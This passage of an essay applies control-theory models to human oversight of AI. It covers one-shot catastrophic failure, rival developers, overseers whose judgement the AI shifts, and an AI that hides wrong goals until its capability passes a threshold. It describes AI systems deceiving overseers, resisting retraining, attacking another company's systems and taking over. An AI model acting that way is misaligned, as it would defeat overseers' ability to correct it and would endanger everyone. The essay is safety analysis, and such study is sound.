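Another reader replied that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, so nobody can plot a realistic course to steer back to. The reader mentioned an earlier use of the same metaphor, Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018. In the fictional dialogue, people want to fly to the Moon but have not yet discovered orbital mechanics. Alfonso expects a pilot to correct the course. Beth agrees that nobody can predict the exact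 path and that the pilot will have to steer. But she worries that steering fins may stop working at high altitude, and that nobody can sketch the path of even a simplified rocket.

Fins steer by pushing against air, so in space their corrective gain k would be zero, however well they had worked in the atmosphere. Similarly, retraining could fail on an AI very different from those on which developers had tested it. The dialogue doesn't show that retraining would fail this way, but it does show that a pessimist can accept Millidge's case for steering and still ask how anyone knows the steering will work. Engineers can use rough models because they have some idea how large the errors are.

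Without an agreed x, overseers can still use the earlier formulas to see which quantities matter, but not to calculate how much delay is safe. They can partly compensate by choosing a narrow target, such as being able to shut down a given system within an hour, and testing whether they meet it.

### Losses that allow no second attempt

Saab lost two Gripens and redesigned the control laws after each crash. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that developers of artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have no chance to make such corrections, because a serious enough failure would kill everyone who could learn from it.

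One of the essay's examples is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s. NASA designed it to accept software updates so that engineers could fix problems after launch. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA lost contact permanently. In the simple model, this correction set k to zero. A retraining run that accidentally taught an AI to resist retraining could also set k to zero.

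Another example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky argues that AI testing has a similar but larger gap, because developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on the results for systems that could.

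A reader of the essay restated its examples in control terms. Viking 1 lost its only means of correction, and the Mars Observer drifted with no sensor to detect the problem. France built the Maginot Line to hold off a German invasion, but underestimated how fast the Germans would advance and overestimated how fast it could respond. All three failures fit the simple model, so the theorems still apply. But overseers can't find the numbers to put into them in the usual way, because they can't locate the edge of the recoverable region by crossing it.

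In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith replies to an earlier form of the argument. People sometimes succeed at complex tasks, such as landing on the Moon, on the first try by learning enough from similar tasks with lower stakes. Developers can also learn from non-catastrophic failures, for instance by catching an AI that tries to take over. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* adds that engineers don't have to build the same bridge 100 times before relying on it.

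Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker AI, so the disagreement is about whether they can learn enough. Bridge builders and the planners of the Moon landing could extrapolate from tests because they knew the physics. Until AI developers have a comparable theory, the single-attempt argument is strong for AI that could take over the world. The argument does not apply to the many smaller losses of control that people can survive and study, such as OpenAI's incidents in 2026.

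A wider margin matters a great deal if a loss of control would be permanent. Suppose that in the six-month example, the deviation x stays between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time under random disturbances. With a gain of 0.3 per month, x would take about 19 years on average to first reach 3 in either direction, and about 450 years to reach 4. This calculation assumes normally distributed disturbances and constant conditions. Rare large shocks would shorten both times.

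### Many developers, each with its own loop

AI developers affect each other, whereas a stick balanced on one person's hand doesn't tip over the stick on someone else's. For example, competition can lead a developer to cut back on checks, and one company's agents can attack another's systems, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's.

By the small-gain theorem, as given in the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), two stable systems that feed into each other remain stable if one passes on less than it receives and the other passes on no more than it receives. In the simple model, suppose two developers each have a six-month doubling time and a gain of 0.3 per month, and each adds c times its own deviation to the other's every month. The pair is stable if c is below 0.18. If one developer lowers its gain to 0.12, which would still be enough to keep it stable alone, the limit on c falls to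 0.029.

If the rival developer stops correcting altogether, no effort by the careful one can stabilize the pair. With c at 0.03 and a gain of 0.3, the careful developer's deviation ends up at about a tenth of its rival's and doubles about as fast. A higher gain would reduce that fraction but not slow the growth. The earlier single-loop results therefore hold for a company's own systems only while its rivals also keep theirs under control.

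Carlsmith distinguishes several ways in which AI systems could disempower people. A single system might do so alone, several might coordinate, or several might seek power independently of each other. In the last case, timing would matter. In the simple model, suppose two unrelated incidents each raise x by 1.5, and overseers can correct at most 0.3 per month. If both happen at once, x rises to 3, beyond the recoverable limit of 2.6. If they happen six months apart, overseers working at full effort can reduce x to 0.4 before the second incident raises it to 1.9, which they can still reverse.

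Having several developers also has an advantage. Carlsmith hopes that the rest of the world, including other AI systems, can stay strong enough that no single AI could take over. But people would depend on AI systems to restrain each other, and would have to prevent them from coordinating. Yudkowsky adds that this arrangement could itself fail, with no chance to try again.

### Overseers whose judgement the AI shapes

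AI overseers get information and advice from the systems they oversee, which might gradually lead them to think things are going well when they aren't. A person balancing a stick doesn't face this problem, because the stick can't influence their judgment. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore treat a person's beliefs and intentions as part of the system they model, and let the AI's outputs change them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a related problem. It draws on the political theorist Philip Pettit's view that people can contest an authority only if they can tell when it interferes arbitrarily, and argues that this requires cognitive abilities similar to the authority's.

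In an invented extension of the simple model, overseers compare the current state with a standard r, which starts at zero but slowly moves towards whatever they have become used to:

dx/dt = p·x − k·(x − r)

dr/dt = m·(x − r)

If p and m are both above zero, no gain can stabilize this pair of equations, because the determinant of the system is −m·p, and a negative determinant means that one direction grows. Suppose the uncorrected deviation doubles every six months, the gain is 0.3 per month, and the standard closes 2% of the gap each month. The deviation then doubles about every 5.4 years, and the overseers notice only about a third of it because their standard has shifted by the other two thirds.

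The earlier rule that any gain above p works without delay therefore fails, and oversight becomes harder. However, a modest remedy can restore stability. If something also pulls the standard back towards its original value at a rate n, the loop is stable when

n > m·p / (k − p)

In this example, n only has to be slightly over 1% per month. Overseers might achieve this with written standards, old test results, and reviewers who work without AI. AI's influence also does not necessarily weaken overseers. Carro and colleagues found that people's judgement improved when they read debates between AI systems.

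### Sudden changes and large deviations

Most of the earlier theorems describe a linear plant that changes smoothly near its balance point. Further away, the best controller can take a different form. Mannini and Rawlings prove that the best response to an opponent with a fixed budget is proportional to the deviation only within a certain region around the set-point. Outside that region, a nonlinear rule is better, even though the plant is still linear.

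The idea of a recoverable region still applies despite this difference. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) uses reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a controller can reach its goal safely no matter what an opponent with limited moves does. The method works for nonlinear systems and accounts for limits on the controller's force. But it needs equations or a good simulation of the system, and Bajcsy and Fisac note that older versions with formal guarantees did not scale to systems with many variables. Learned approximations now scale much better.

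A new model can also make the deviation jump instead of growing gradually. In the earlier example with a three-month delay and a maximum correction of 0.3 per month, overseers could recover from a deviation of up to 1.8. A jump of 2 would be too large, even if the deviation had changed smoothly for years and never exceeded 0.1. But large deviations may level off by themselves, which would make recovery easier than the linear formula implies.

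### If the AI's aims are wrong from the start

The reader who replied to Millidge about an AI with the wrong goals from the start also points out that pessimists do not claim that small errors grow. This reader does not share the pessimists' conclusion and guesses that future AI will probably keep doing what it says it will.

Pessimists expect a misaligned AI to accept correction only while it is weak, so good behaviour today doesn't reassure them. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worry about future AI systems that would be smarter than humanity as a whole, not about any existing one. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander asks why an AI would not take moral rules to heart, as most children do, instead of obeying them only until it had enough power to break them. Yudkowsky answers that this involves several separate problems, and he expects all of them to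 occur at once.

The simple model can represent this view without any unstable growth. Set p to zero, let g stand for how wrong the AI's goals are, and let c(t) be its capability. The AI starts to push only when its capability passes a threshold c*:

dx/dt = −u + g·max(0, c(t) − c*)

Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles every six months, c* is 8, and g is 0.05. For the first 18 months, the AI behaves exactly like one with perfect goals, for which g is zero. Less than five months later, its push exceeds the overseers' maximum correction of 0.3 per month. The overseers could not have predicted this by measuring p beforehand, and during the first 18 months they would have had no visible deviations to correct, however quickly they could act. They would have had to discover and change g in that time, for example by reading the AI's goals from its internal activity.

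This is a serious objection to relying on behaviour alone, but it assumes a sharp threshold before which AI hides its harmful goals. Sam Marks, quoted by a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, argues that AI may behave deceptively before it can do so competently, which would give developers some chances to learn. The incidents of 2026 show that AI can reveal bad behaviour well before it could take over, but they can't show whether it would reveal all of its harmful goals that early.

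### Which results carry over

In this table, a theorem is a result whose proof doesn't depend on any particular equations for AI. A rough guide shows what to measure and which changes would help, but its numbers may be wrong.

| Earlier result | How it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No controller can hold a growing deviation that no sensor detects | Theorem | The argument covers every kind of controller |
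| Overseers cannot distinguish two states that fit all the readings equally well | Theorem | It depends only on logic |
| With n bits of information, a controller can choose among at most 2ⁿ corrections | Theorem | It is a counting argument |
| Delay must stay below 1/p or 2/p | Rough guide | It assumes a constant p and a fixed, linear controller |
| The recoverable region halves with each doubling time of delay | Rough guide | Growth may jump or level off |
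| Overseers need one bit per doubling time | Rough guide | It holds near the balance point, if something has measured the state |
| An opponent cannot hold the deviation above W/(k − p) | Rough guide | Developers have to enforce W and protect the controller |
| Without delay, any gain above p is enough | Not at all | Shifting standards or an uncontrolled rival can defeat any gain |
| Designers can choose the best estimator and the best controller separately | Not at all | An AI may change its behaviour in response to how overseers test and correct it |
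| Bode's integral gives the lowest possible peak sensitivity | Not at all | Human institutions are not fixed, linear controllers, and nobody has measured their bandwidth |
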